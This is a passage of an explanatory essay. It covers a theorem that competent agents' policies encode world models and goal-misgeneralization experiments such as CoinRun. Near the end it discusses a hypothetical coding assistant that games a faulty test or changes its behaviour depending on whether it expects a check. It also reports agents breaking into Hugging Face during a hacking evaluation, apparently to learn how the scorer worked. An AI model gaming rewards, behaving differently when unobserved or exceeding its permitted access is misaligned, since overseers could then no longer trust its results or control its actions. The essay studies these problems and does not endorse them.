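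The proof infers the environment's probabilities from choices between two sub-goals. As a simplified example, suppose that pulling a lever lights a green lamp with probability 0.3, which we don't know. We tell the agent that it will pull the lever ten times, and that it must first bet on either "at most r green lamps" or "more than r". Its chances of winning are:

| r | At most r | More than r |
|---|---|---|
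| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% |

As we raise r from 0, a perfect agent keeps betting on "more than r" until r is 3, then switches. We can work out from this switch alone that the lamp's probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a hundred pulls, the agent would switch at 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

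A less competent agent gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, the agent may make the wrong bet whenever that bet wins at least half as often as the right one. The agent could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, but it would still have to bet on "more than 1" and "at most 4". Repeating the procedure for each action in each state gives an estimate of the whole environment.

The example also shows why some of the assumptions matter. The agent must be able to return to the lever after each pull, and the lever must behave the same way every time.

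If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.3, the error is at most 0.065 with a perfect agent at depth 101. The same bound holds at depth 10,001 for an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as a perfect one. Long sequences of goals are therefore informative even if the agent usually fails at them.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the possible error for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times that probability, so the agent needn't have learned that the event can happen.

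### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that their result doesn't extend to agents that are good only at goals they must achieve with their next action. Suppose such an agent wants a green lamp and has two levers. If it is perfect at this task and pulls the first lever, that lever must be at least as likely to work as the second. But the levers might work 100% and 99% of the time, or 1% and 0%, so the agent's choice puts no useful limit on either probability. The ten-pull bets can provide such a limit, because each value of r lets us compare the lever with a number that we chose.

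Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience, and those with more experience could handle longer goals. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of goal the agents could handle competently. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

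The assumption that the agent sees everything is unrealistic, and Richens and colleagues listed it as a limitation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. Its proof also requires less generality from the agents, which need to handle only goals made up of two different sub-goals.

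Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. In his view, a robot can keep looking at its surroundings instead of storing a description of them. This may work well for walking around a table, where the robot can correct each step, but it doesn't help with the lever, because the agent has to bet before the first lamp lights.

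### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues proved that a competent agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The word "contain" suggests that we would also find a model inside the agent if we opened it up, which they acknowledge they haven't shown.

A policy determines what the agent would do for any goal after any history, not just what it has done. But a lookup table can supply a policy too. Suppose an engineer who knows that the lever works 30% of the time writes down the best bet for every r and every number of pulls up to a hundred. We could recover 0.3 from this table just as we could from a planning agent, even though the table doesn't contain that number or calculate probabilities. Similarly, we can work out roughly when the moon will be new or full from a tide table that doesn't list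 the moon's phases.

The theorem therefore shows only that someone who knows the right procedure can compute a model from the agent's choices. This is still informative, because nobody can build or train an agent that wins these bets reliably unless information about the lever gets into it. The engineer, for example, had to find out about the lever before writing the table.

We can also predict how the agent would fail. Suppose someone changes the lever so that it works 60% of the time, and the agent has no chance to find out. If it keeps betting on "at most 3" in ten pulls, it will win about 5% of the time, while the other bet would win about 95% of the time.

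To show that an agent uses a stored model, researchers would have to change something inside the agent. If it calculates every bet from a single stored estimate of 0.3, changing that estimate to 0.6 should move the switch from 3 to 6 for ten pulls, and from 30 to 60 for a hundred. Changing one entry in the engineer's table would change only one bet.

Richens and colleagues warn that using such interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. They argue that expecting the agent to adapt correctly to a changed representation assumes that it already has a causal model. A proof that started from that expectation would be flawed, but an experiment doesn't have to assume the result. With the engineer's table, for example, the change wouldn't spread to the other bets.

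Even with such an experiment, we would have found only one of Altair's three parts. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so we can't use it to find out what a successful agent is pursuing. A planner works out what to do from a model and a goal, and an observer who knows the model and the behaviour can try to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues instead infer the model from the goal and the behaviour.

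### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that success can be misleading about a system's goals. They trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

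Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent that reliably reached the coin at the end of each level. When they put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end of the level. It could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" predicted the same behaviour in every training level, so success in those levels couldn't show which goal the agent had learned, however many it played.

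The agent still got some of the coins because they were sometimes in its path. To allow for this, the team calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The real agent missed the coin slightly less often, so the coin may have had a small influence on its behaviour.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In those levels, running to the right could miss the reward.

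The training levels fitted several possible goals, including getting the coin, running to the right and heading for the end wall. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

The training method also used a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin didn't significantly change them. Someone who had looked inside the system and mistaken the critic's estimates for its objective would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. As with the forgotten chess puzzles, a value stored in one part of a system didn't determine what the system did.

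In a separate test on a small grid, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to calculate the probability that a policy was an agent. One policy always found the goal, and another always went to where the goal had been in training. Both had a 99.99% probability of being agents. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else had a probability of about 7%. The calculation picked out the goal-directed policies, but the team still had to move the goal to see which place each policy was heading for.

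*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later replicated the result and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level in training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, and the difference could plausibly come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper reports that a training method corrected the problem by letting the agent continue to learn in the new levels without any information about rewards.

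These experiments don't show whether the agent searches for a route to the right or just reacts to what is on the screen, like the imagined network that turned towards red patches.

### Different motives, same reward

A behavioural selection argument from 2025 applies the same point to the motives of AI systems in general. Training strengthens whatever leads to rewarded behaviour. If several motives would lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one the system ends up with.

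Suppose a coding assistant's programs pass every test in training. The assistant might be trying to write programs that work, to earn the reward, or to keep people using it so that it can pursue some other aim later. Its programs would be the same in each case, as long as passing the tests by writing good code was the best way to achieve what it wanted.

Suppose one test contains a mistake, so that only a faulty program can pass. An assistant that wants working code should fail this test, while one that wants the reward should pass it. An assistant that wants to stay in use could do either, depending on whether it expects someone to check, so its behaviour could match that of either of the other two.

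Several motives may fit the same training without being equally likely. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to learn substitutes for the intended goal that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback, because these are easier to learn. They compared this to human evolution, which has left people caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

Another of their experiments seems to fit this expectation. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key. They then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Finding keys had been a good way to earn rewards when keys were scarce, and keys were more common than rewards.

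More varied training can rule out some motives, as the randomly placed coins did, but only those that would have led to different behaviour in the situations it includes. A similar question about motive arose when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. They might have been trying to steal the answers or to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' written reasoning and concluded that learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive.
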